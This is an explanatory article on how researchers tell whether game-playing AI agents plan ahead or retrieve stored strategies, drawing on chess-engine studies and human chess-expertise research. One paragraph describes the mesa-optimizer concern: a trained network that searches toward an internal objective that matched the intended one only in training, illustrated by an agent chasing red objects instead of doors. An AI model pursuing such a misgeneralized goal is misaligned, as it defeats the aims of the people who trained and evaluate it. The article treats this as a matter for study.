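# How to tell whether a game-playing AI agent plans ahead or retrieves memorized strategies

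## What planning and retrieval are, and why winning does not tell them apart

A game-playing AI agent can choose good moves by planning or by retrieval. Planning means forming possible sequences of future actions, predicting their consequences and choosing a move based on those predictions. Retrieval means matching the present situation to the closest type in a stored set, called a strategy library, and giving the response that goes with it. The two methods often lead to the same move, so winning is weak evidence of which one an agent uses. Researchers have therefore devised more targeted tests. Some change something that affects planning but not retrieval, such as the payoffs, the rules or the time available for a move. Others look for traces of future moves in the activity of the agent's neural network.

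Two chess players can find the same winning move, one by planning and the other by retrieval, and the scoresheet would be the same for both. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses as an illustration a puzzle in which White's only winning move is a knight to the square g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A player can find the knight move by working out this line, which is three moves long if each player's action counts as one move (chess players would call it a half-move). But a player who has seen many attacks of this sort may play the knight move on sight, because giving up a knight near the king has usually won when a rook was ready to move to the edge of the board.

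### Policy networks, value functions and tree search

Many of the strongest chess and Go programs combine learned judgement with an explicit search. The learned part consists of a policy network, a neural network that takes a game state and outputs a probability for each move, and a value function, which estimates how well the game will turn out from a given state. The search is often a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each visit starts at the root and follows moves that the policy network rates as likely or that scored well in earlier visits. When the visit reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds the position, applies the value function to it, and averages the estimate into the record of every move on the way there. After a set number of visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

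A program of this kind trains by self-play, meaning it plays games against itself. Training adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search favored, and the value function towards the game results. The improved networks then guide a better search, which produces better examples for the next round. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero follows its design.

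The policy network can also play alone. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's network reaches an Elo rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass, without tree search. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score.) Few people play that well. Nobody programmed look-ahead into the network itself, and the rating doesn't show whether the network learned it in training.

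### What counts as planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it meets three conditions: it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. An agent that always ran through one habitual sequence without predicting where it led would fail the second condition. A network whose activity revealed its likely next moves without affecting them would fail the third, even if those moves could be predicted accurately from the activity.

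Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, usually require a planning agent to consult an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because they want to look for planning inside a puzzle-playing network that has no such component. They note that their definition is close to those used in other fields. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

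In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues prefer to judge planning by behaviour rather than mechanism. They observe that most definitions stress explicit look-ahead rather than the foresight it produces, and they ask whether a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should not also count as planning. Under the three conditions, such a network plans only if it forms and evaluates plans itself, and its moves may never show whether it does. This stricter definition is the right one for telling planning from retrieval, because a purely behavioural one would count a good enough retriever as a planner.

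Look-ahead means using predicted moves along at least one line of play to choose the present move. Search means look-ahead that compares several lines. In the knight puzzle, a player who considers only the line knight, pawn, rook, mate has looked ahead, and a player who also tries a different first move and rejects it has searched. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead along a single line in Leela's network, but did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

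Used alone, "planning" means decision-time planning, which an agent does before a move in order to choose that move. In background planning, an agent uses a model of the game during training to improve its policy or value function, and may then act without consulting a model.

Planning depth is also easy to confuse with horizon. Planning depth is the number of future moves a player works out before acting. Horizon is how far ahead the benefits of an action lie, whether or not anyone worked them out at the time. An agent can have a long horizon and a planning depth of zero, as a small calculation shows.

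### Acting far-sightedly without looking ahead

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. If it turns left, it collects 1 point and the game ends. If it turns right, it enters a corridor, earns nothing for its first two moves and collects 10 points on the third. Each move of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The agent keeps a number for each action at each place, starting at zero. After every move, it replaces the number for that action with the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the highest number at the place it reached.

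On the first trip to the right, only the last step earns a reward, so its number becomes 10. On the second trip, the middle step's number becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the third trip, the right turn's number becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Once the agent has also tried the left turn, whose number is 1, it goes right at the junction because 8.1 is greater than 1. It gives up a guaranteed point for a prize three moves away, so its horizon is three moves, even though it only compares two stored numbers at the junction.

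If the 10 points are removed, the agent still turns right at first. Each trip updates the numbers only one step further back, as it did when the agent was learning about the prize, so the agent makes three fruitless trips before the number for the right turn drops to 0 and it goes left. An agent that had the new payoffs and calculated where the corridor led before moving would go left at once.

### Four kinds of agent

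A literal lookup table stores one move for each game state and nothing else. It would work for tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand positions. It cannot generalize between similar positions, so a move stored for one chess position does not give it a move for another that differs by a single pawn.

A strategy library that generalizes by similarity stores types of situation instead. One entry might cover every position in which a knight can attack two valuable pieces at once, and recommend moving the knight to the square where it does so. Jenner and colleagues say a network could learn this attack, called a fork, from the geometry of the board alone. Such an agent can play well in positions it has never met, but it goes wrong when two positions look alike and need different moves.

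An amortized planner is a network trained to reproduce the choices of a search, so that it can act without running one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built one for chess. They took 10 million human games, had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, and trained a network of 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The program rates every legal move and plays the highest-rated one. In one game, a smaller version passed over a knight move that would have forced mate in three turns and chose a move that forced it in five, because both fell into the top class of winning chances. Because the program carries no plan from one turn to the next, it can switch between winning lines, and it sometimes fails to win.

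An agent that looks ahead works out future moves from the current position before choosing each move. AlphaZero does this with tree search. A neural network might also do it internally, without a separate search program.

Real agents can belong to more than one of these kinds. AlphaZero calculates, but it uses learned judgement to choose which lines to follow and to assess the positions where they end. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined is an amortized planner by training, because it learned from the output of tree searches run by an earlier model, but they also found look-ahead inside it. Ruoss and colleagues allow that their own network might do something similar. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a transformer could in principle carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers. When they varied the number of layers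 and kept the number of parameters constant, an 8-layer network solved 79.5% of a set of puzzles and a 2-layer network solved 54.7%. Those two results fit the idea, but a 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, solving only 40.5%, and the gains stopped at about 16 layers.

### Which kind training favours, and why evaluators care

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a rough argument about when training will produce a network that searches. Suppose that an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. A network that can do x bits of optimization for itself, at the moment of acting, costs f(x) of those bits to build. Whatever is left of the training effort has to spread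 over all N situations, while the network's own effort goes entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this sum largest. One more bit of optimization at run time adds 1 to the sum and takes away f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the training cost of that extra bit. It pays whenever the cost is below N. If the extra bit costs 50 bits of training, search is worth having in any environment with more than 50 such situations, and chess would seem to have vastly more.

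Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weakest assumption for chess is that every situation needs its own policy. Chess positions share features such as forks and pawn structures, which a strategy library exploits, so the effective N may be far smaller than the number of positions. They also expect a penalty on computing time to favor rules of thumb worked out during training over search. The argument gives a reason to look for learned search in game-playing networks, but it can't show whether a particular network has it.

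The difference matters to evaluators because a planner may find a new and effective course of action in situations that nobody tested, while an agent that only retrieves memorized strategies can only repeat old responses. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective, and they worry that this objective may have matched the intended one only in training. In their example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might navigate skilfully to red objects that are not doors once the doors are blue.

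### Why winning does not settle it

Programs that work in clearly different ways can get almost identical results. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network of Ruoss and colleagues completely solved 95.4% without any explicit search, and AlphaZero solved 95.6% with 400 visits per move. AlphaZero was stronger in games between programs, but the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Very few of the puzzle positions had occurred in the network's training data, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorization cannot explain its play. This rules out a literal table of stored positions, but not a library that generalizes, because such a library needs no exact match.

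A philosophical argument goes further and holds that no amount of play could settle the matter, even in principle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell a machine from a person. Programmers give the machine an enormous but finite list of every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It does the same after each reply. The machine responds sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*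 (2015) treats the worry that the behaviour was "just memorized" as the best argument against such tests.

The chess version is a table that lists the move a strong engine would make in every possible position. It would match the engine in every game, including games nobody has played, without calculating anything. In Block's own chess example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other, and copies each opponent's moves onto the other board. Both games contain brilliant chess, but the grandmasters devise all the moves.

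The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the definition he is arguing against, which treats intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

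For a real program on a real computer, though, the size of the table matters. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Copeland and Proudfoot make this point about Turing's test, arguing that a table too large to exist does not undermine a test meant for the actual world. He adds that Dowe and Hajek would require any candidate to be of reasonable size, which forces it to compress its information. The same reasoning applies to games. Chess has far more positions than any network could store, so a program that plays well in many positions it has never seen is not a literal table.

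The storage argument does not rule out every form of retrieval. Small games still fit into a table, and so do the frequently repeated openings of large ones. More importantly, compressing a table turns it into a strategy library. Block himself suggests that a machine combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks might do as well in the Turing test as most people.

McDermott also objects to the argument, saying that nobody would have to write the table by hand because an automatic procedure could derive it from a program that models a mind. The table would then be an optimized version of that program, and if the program deserves to be called intelligent, it is hard to see why the table does not. An amortized planner is somewhat like such a table, since its training condenses the results of a search into a network. But whether the table deserves to be called intelligent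 is a separate question from whether it works out consequences when it answers, and Block is right that it does not work them out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the remedy for a misleading behavioural test may be a better behavioural test.

### What each kind of agent should do under test

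Guez and colleagues expect three things of an agent that plans. It should cope with many different situations, because it can calculate afresh in each one. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position. And it should play better when it has more time to think. Bush and colleagues warn that complex learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour, so behavioural tests need supporting evidence from inside the network. The table gives the predictions for a pure example of each kind of agent; a mixed agent should fall in between.

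| Test | Lookup table | Strategy library | Amortized planner | Agent that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs, no retraining | Old move | Old move | Old move, because training built in the old payoffs | New best move, once it has the new payoffs |
| Unfamiliar position | No entry | Good if a stored type fits, poor if the likeness misleads | Good near the training data, worse further away | Good if the decisive moves lie within its planning depth |
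| Altered rules | Old move, perhaps an illegal one | Old response to the nearest type | Ratings that suit the old rules | Adapts if its predictions follow the new rules |
| Opponent trained to find blind spots | Repeats the same loss | Loses where a position resembles the wrong type | Loses where its ratings depart from the search it imitates | Avoids traps within its planning depth, may miss deeper ones |
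| More computing time | No gain | No gain | No gain | Better moves, up to a limit |
| Examination of the network | Stored entries only | Features of the present position | Ratings of present moves; any trace of future moves has no effect on the choice | Future moves, and altering them alters the present move |

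## Pattern knowledge and look-ahead in human experts

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over whether chess masters win by calculating further ahead than other players or by recognizing more patterns. In an influential 1946 study, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players, and did so sooner, but they examined about as many positions and looked about as far ahead. Even the grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations.

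A memory task separated the players much more sharply. De Groot showed them a position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. As Gobet recounts in *Expert Memory* (1998), de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after a 2 to 5 second look, while the weakest player, a good amateur, barely reached 50%. De Groot concluded that years of practice had changed how masters perceive a position.

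The finding about search came from few players, and most comparisons were between grandmasters and people who were already experts. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet repeated the thinking-aloud task with 48 Swiss players in four groups of 12. They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move in one of de Groot's positions. The table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Elo rating | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average planning depth, in moves | Minutes before searching |
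|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The groups did not differ reliably in the number of positions they examined. Average planning depth rose by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 Elo points, though the only reliable difference was between the masters and the class B players. The masters were also more selective, considering half as many first moves as the class A players. Elo rating explained 29.2% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still explained 17.6% after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions. Strong players therefore seem to have some advantage besides how much they search. However, the experiment used only one position and did not measure pattern recognition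 directly.

### From chunks to templates

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed chunking theory to explain de Groot's results. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a player stores in long-term memory as a single unit, such as the pawns in front of a castled king. Chase and Simon timed players as they rebuilt positions and treated a long pause as the boundary between two chunks. Their master recalled more and larger chunks than weaker players did. They proposed that everyone's short-term memory holds about seven items, but each of a master's items can cover several pieces.

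A player finds the right chunk through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on the board. One test might check for a white king on g1, and the next for a pawn on g2. Each answer leads to another test until the path ends at a stored chunk. In the theory, a test takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition feels immediate, but learning a new chunk takes about 8 seconds. Simon and Gilmartin used a computer simulation of the memory task to estimate that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Simon and Chase thought that learning that many would take at least ten years.

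Chunks also help a player choose moves. A chunk can serve as the "if" part of a rule whose "then" part is an action, so recognizing the pattern brings a possible move to mind. The player can make that move on an imagined board, which Chase and Simon called the mind's eye, then recognize chunks in the resulting position and repeat the process. The chunks and their rules form a strategy library that supplies both immediate responses and moves to examine in look-ahead.

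Later memory experiments exposed a weakness in the theory. Charness (1976) made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. If players had held the position only in short-term memory, the other task should have erased it, but recall fell by just 6 to 8%. In other experiments, masters saw several positions in a row for a few seconds each and could rebuild four or five of them reasonably well. The theory can't explain this if players need eight seconds to store each new chunk in long-term memory and can hold only seven small chunks in short-term memory.

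Gobet and Simon's *Templates in chess memory* (1996) deals with this problem by letting frequently used chunks grow into templates. A template has a core, a large chunk common to one type of position, and slots for the details that vary. A slot forms when the discrimination net tests the same square or the same kind of piece in several branches below a chunk. For example, if positions of one type differ mainly in where Black's bishop stands, the template can acquire a slot for the bishop.

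When a player meets a position of that type, the discrimination net leads to the template's core. The player then fills slots from the board in about a second or less, and may rely on default values for the others. The completed template gives access to information the player has linked to it, such as the opening that produces these positions, a typical plan, a promising move or a judgement about who stands better. The player can try the suggested move in the mind's eye, and the new position then goes through the same process.

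Because a template has slots, it can fit many positions that no player has seen before. It is therefore the human counterpart of a stored strategy that an AI agent applies to similar positions.

### How a template shortens a search

In the position that the Swiss players studied, White has knights on c3 and e5 and a bishop on a2. The best move, capturing on d5 with the bishop, gives White a winning position. Of the 48 players, 15 chose it. The second-best move, capturing on c6 with the e5 knight, gives White a solid advantage. Two players chose losing moves, one of which was a capture on f7 with the same knight.

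A player without a suitable template has to generate possible moves and follow each one until its result is clear. If only two moves deserve attention at every turn, a search nine moves deep covers 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 512 = 1,022 positions. With a template, the player could recall the capture on d5 immediately. The template could also include a judgement of the positions that follow, which would let the player stop sooner. A search that stops after five moves covers only 62 positions.

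The Swiss results show how much such judgement matters. According to de Groot's analysis, a player who can assess the final positions never needs to look more than nine moves ahead to see that White is winning. One class A player followed a line for 23 moves, while the longest line from any master was 14. Gobet suggests that the class A player could not judge the intermediate positions and had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame.

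Templates can also lengthen a search, because a player who has linked a sequence of moves to a pattern can run through it with little effort and look further beyond it. Gobet proposes that improving players learn such links first and search more as a result, then learn evaluations and need to search less. This would explain why, in a study by Saariluoma, masters examined 52 positions on average and still stronger players examined 23. The Swiss masters, however, searched deeper than everyone else. Gobet's explanation is that they were not yet strong enough to show the decline. Template theory can accommodate either result, so we can't tell how much a player relies on patterns by counting the positions they examine.

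### Evidence for recognition

Strong players take in positions too quickly for deliberate analysis. In an experiment that Gobet describes, masters correctly placed about 70% of the pieces in a game position after seeing it for one second, and close to 90% after two seconds. During the first five seconds of viewing a position, masters also look at more of the board than novices do, and more often at important squares.

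Masters' advantage in recalling positions comes from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, not from better memory in general. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, their master lost nearly all of the advantage. Later experiments found that a small advantage remains. CHREST, the computer model of template theory, predicts this because a random arrangement can contain a familiar group by chance.

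In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (2015), Gong, Ericsson and Moxley looked for chunks without relying on pauses. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Each participant saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it, then repeated the task with the same position. The researchers counted pieces as a chunk if the participant recalled them together both times, with no other piece in between. For game positions, players and non-players differed in almost every characteristic of their chunks, and the largest chunk tended to be bigger for stronger players. These results are good evidence that players store patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns determine which moves they choose, because the participants only had to remember the board.

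Games with little thinking time test the choice of moves directly, because a player who depends on long calculation should play much worse in them. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), also by Gobet and Simon, uses the results of the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in simultaneous matches against national teams of four to eight players. His rated strength was only slightly lower than in tournaments, where he had far more time for each move. Gobet and Simon took this as support for recognition, and Calderwood and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion in 1988 from the quality of moves in speed chess.

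Chabris and Hearst criticized both studies in 2003. Calderwood and colleagues had relied on two grandmasters' subjective ratings of the moves, and in games at normal speed those ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players. Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet later supplied figures showing that they varied considerably, with a median performance of 2682 and the middle half of the results covering a range of about 200 Elo points.

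### Evidence for search and conceptual knowledge

The psychologist Dennis Holding was the main early opponent of chunking theory. According to his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters are stronger because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately and know more general principles. Holding argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect differences in search. He also held that masters remember the gist of a position, which does not require recognizing specific chunks. Gobet objects that Holding described the theory only in words, with too little detail to build a working model or derive firm predictions.

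Chabris and Hearst used a computer program to find blunders in grandmaster games, and Gobet discusses their results in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. They defined a blunder as a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. Grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. In blindfold games at about the rapid speed, they made 7.63, not reliably different from the ordinary rapid rate. Chabris and Hearst concluded that extra time for analysis improves play substantially.

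Gobet reads the same numbers as support for recognition. The players had less than a sixth of the time, yet blunders rose by only 36.5%, and he argues that the increase should have been larger if they depended on search. That does not follow, because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. If a player considers three moves in every position, examining a sixth as many positions makes the search only about 1.6 moves shallower. Gobet's stronger point is that nobody had a quantitative prediction to compare the increase with. He also points out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters.

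A more controlled approach is to vary the thinking time on the same kind of problem, as Moxley and colleagues (2012) did with expert players and complex positions. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) presents the result as evidence that players do better to deliberate than to trust their intuition. The result is also evidence of search, because recognition should be complete within seconds. However, extra time also lets a player recognize patterns in the positions reached during the search.

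Other evidence points to conceptual knowledge that is hard to classify as either recognition or search. Gobet and Simon (1996) stress that the meaning of a pattern depends on its place on the board. A white knight on c3, behind pawns on c4 and d4, controls eight squares, but if the whole group is moved two columns to the left, the knight controls only four. Different arrangements can also share a concept. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* gives the example of the "bad bishop", a bishop that stands on squares of the same colour as several of its own pawns. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop and have no visible arrangement of pieces in common.

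In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* (2018), Lane and Chang tested whether chess knowledge contributes to memory for positions. They measured 79 players' memory and factual chess knowledge, and collected data on how much each had played and studied. Knowledge and memory correlated at 0.67. After controlling for experience, knowledge still explained 16% of the variation in memory, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, explained another 13%. These correlations don't prove that knowledge improves recall, but they make it harder to treat good recall as purely a measure of familiarity with visual patterns.

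How much people search also depends on the problem. Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions and found large differences between stronger and weaker players in search depth and in the number of positions examined. Some of the totals were ten times those of earlier studies. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) reports similar flexibility outside chess. Participants traced a path through a grid to collect up to eight gems without visiting any point twice. Some grids could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, and others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each person's path, up to the first time they backtracked, with the paths of eight planning programs that looked from one to eight gems ahead. The best match was usually the program with the smallest depth that could solve the problem.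 The small differences in search that de Groot found may therefore partly reflect positions that required little search.

By this point the two sides disagreed less than their labels suggest. The title of Gobet and Simon's reply to Holding, *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998), states their position. Gobet has built the idea into a computer model called SEARCH, in which recognition supplies most of the moves considered. When the model has 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, templates generate 62% of the moves it considers, chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. If recognition and search are parts of one process, it is more useful to ask how much each contributes in a given task than which one a player uses. Answering that requires a way to measure them separately.

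### Estimating planning depth from people's moves

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues tried to make such a measurement. Chess is too complicated for a model to predict individual players' moves well, so they used a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, enough to reward planning, and the participants did not come to it with years of practice.

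Their model of a player uses a value function that counts features of the board, such as unfinished rows, and multiplies each count by a weight. The model then searches by always extending the principal variation, the line that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two possible moves, with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and considers three replies by White. If White's best reply leaves Black with 0.3, the first move's value drops to 0.3, and the model turns to the second move. The model also discards moves that look poor at first sight, which saves time but can make it miss a winning sequence.

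To imitate human mistakes, the model adds random noise to its values and leaves out some of the features on the board before each move. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention. They fitted the feature weights, noise level, omission rate and extent of search to each participant's moves. They then measured planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's search tree.

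The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, in games that 40 people played against each other. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the value function, the tree search and the oversights to predict choices well. Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from people's and were right only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

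Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested their model against data they had not used to fit it, because a model can match people's moves without working as they do. They added a rule that stops the search once more computation is unlikely to change the decision, then used the size of the resulting tree to predict how long a person would think. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with actual thinking times. In another experiment, they tracked the eyes of ten players and found an average correlation of 0.54 between the squares the model visited in its search and those the players looked at. A player with a stored response for each position would have no obvious reason to look at the squares where later moves might go. However, the correlations are moderate, and some other process that takes longer in difficult positions might also explain the thinking times and eye movements.

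To study learning, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions. The participants gained 90 Elo points on average, with a standard error of 26. By fitting the model to each session, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from each source:

- 36 points from deeper planning
- 46 points from fewer lapses of attention
- a loss of about 7 points from slightly worse feature weights

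These add up to about 75 points, which leaves some of the gain unexplained. Participants also played faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time does not explain their deeper planning. The largest contribution came from noticing features already on the board, which is closer to recognition than to search.

Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if the measure reflects the amount of calculation, but playing strength did not. In the fitted model, players with more time also overlooked more features, which would cancel the benefit of looking further ahead. This explanation needs independent support because the depth estimates come from the same model. Still, the result shows that strength alone can be a poor guide to whether a person planned more.

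Van Opheusden and colleagues repeated the analysis of learning with 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who had each played at least 100 games. Planning depth again rose with experience and oversights fell. This time the feature weights improved as well, probably because the app's users began with worse ones than the laboratory participants did.

The direction of these changes is more certain than the depths themselves. The main model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report. Its random stopping rule often continues the search after its choice of move is settled, and the depth estimates fall when the search stops early. Estimated depth still increases with practice under a range of stopping rules.

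Pattern knowledge may have caused some of the deeper planning. In a memory test, better players were particularly good at rebuilding the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who perceive these features more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper. If so, the 36 points for planning partly reflect better pattern recognition.

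Gobet and Waters, in their response *Searching for answers* (2023), call the work a contribution to an important debate and note that it shows deeper search with improving skill in "a novel, relatively simple board game". The game's simplicity limits what the study can settle about chess. A few features describe four-in-a-row well, while chess has many that players learn only through long experience. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect this knowledge to matter more in chess. Their participants were also beginners improving over hours of play, whereas de Groot compared people who had played for years.

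### Memorized openings

The clearest case of human retrieval is the chess opening, where players memorize long sequences of moves from books and databases. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) used a chess program to find the point in each of 76,562 games from 2008 where one of the players first left the known sequences, and they treated this as the limit of that player's knowledge. Class B players left after 14.3 moves on average and masters after 18.0. About a fifth of the moves in the games came from known openings.

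Chassy and Gobet then estimated how many moves a master has memorized. Suppose that a player with White has prepared one move in every position and is ready for three replies by the opponent. There is one first move to learn, followed by three replies and three answers, then nine replies and nine answers. Continuing to a depth of 18 gives

1 + 2 × (3 + 3² + … + 3⁸) + 3⁹ = 39,364

moves. The same reasoning gives 59,046 moves for Black, or 98,410 altogether, the source of their estimate of about 100,000. The result depends heavily on the number of replies. With two instead of three, the total is only 3,577.

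A player could also find some known moves by thinking rather than remembering them, though Chassy and Gobet think this is unlikely to happen often. They calculate that someone who picked at random among the moves that masters might play would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of following an 18-move sequence. This rules out luck, but a strong player who reasons well would do better than chance. Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as compiled search, because it condenses decades of other people's analysis into moves that a player can recall. This makes it similar to amortized planning, so a perfectly played opening is little evidence of whether the player can plan.

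### Playing outside a familiar opening

Most players specialize in a few openings, so researchers can compare how the same person performs with more or less relevant stored knowledge. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić and colleagues asked expert players to recall positions and solve problems from openings they played and openings they did not. In the openings they played, the experts performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation (200 Elo points) higher. They also solved problems differently in the two conditions.

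Chassy and Gobet say that a grandmaster playing outside their specialist opening would play only at the level of a master. That is a large loss for a player whose general ability to calculate has not changed, although a master is still very strong. The 200-point difference probably understates the contribution of patterns, because a player in an unfamiliar opening still recognizes tactics and endgames that occur in every kind of game.

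### When a familiar solution hides a better one

A familiar method can also stop people from finding a better one, which is called the Einstellung effect (from the German for a mental set). Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that all required the same long method, more than 80% of participants used it again on puzzles that had a much shorter solution. When they then tried a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that hadn't done the five practice puzzles.

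Saariluoma (1990) found the effect in chess experiments, which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008). Players first solved four problems by smothered mate, a well-known checkmate in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces. The next problem allowed a smothered mate and two shorter solutions, and 10 of the 12 players missed both shorter ones.

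A second experiment tested whether players missed the better solution because they didn't look for it or because they couldn't find it. One group of six players received problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Only 11% of their answers were the better solution, and 67% were the familiar one. Another group received the same problems, except that Saariluoma had moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In that group, 69% of players found the better solution. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that players were able to work out the better solution and usually missed it because they had already recognized the familiar one.

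Bilalić and colleagues found that when a familiar solution was present, experts solved the problems about as well as players three standard deviations (600 Elo points) below them. This effect weakened as skill increased, so the players with the most stored patterns were the least likely to be trapped by one. One possible explanation, from template theory, is that a player's discrimination net makes finer distinctions with experience, so a position that looks routine to a weaker player may match a different stored pattern in a stronger player's memory. Another is that stronger players keep searching after finding a move that works. The improvement with skill does not show which of the two is responsible.

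## Changing payoffs and routes without retraining

Saariluoma tested chess players by moving one piece so that a familiar solution stopped working. Psychologists had long used a similar method on animals. They let an animal settle into a routine, then change a payoff or a route and see whether its choices adjust. An animal that plans should adjust before it has had time to relearn the task.

In the classic 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it for ten days, then put food at the end on the eleventh. By the next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout before it was useful to them, which psychologists call latent learning.

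Outcome devaluation makes a reward worse instead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual procedure. An animal learns to press two levers for pellets of two flavours. Away from the levers, the experimenters pair one flavour with illness. They then return the animal to the levers but supply no pellets, so it cannot relearn during the test. If it avoids that flavour's lever, it must have some expectation of what each lever produces, because pressing that lever has never had a bad result. Animals tend to pass this test early in training, but after long training under some conditions they press both levers equally, which psychologists interpret as habit.

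### Three agents in a small maze

Suppose a maze has a start, a left room and a right room. The left room has exits to box A, which holds 4 pellets, and box B, which holds 1. The right room has one exit, to box C, which holds 6. After enough practice, any competent agent turns right at the start, and if it is in the left room, it goes to box A.

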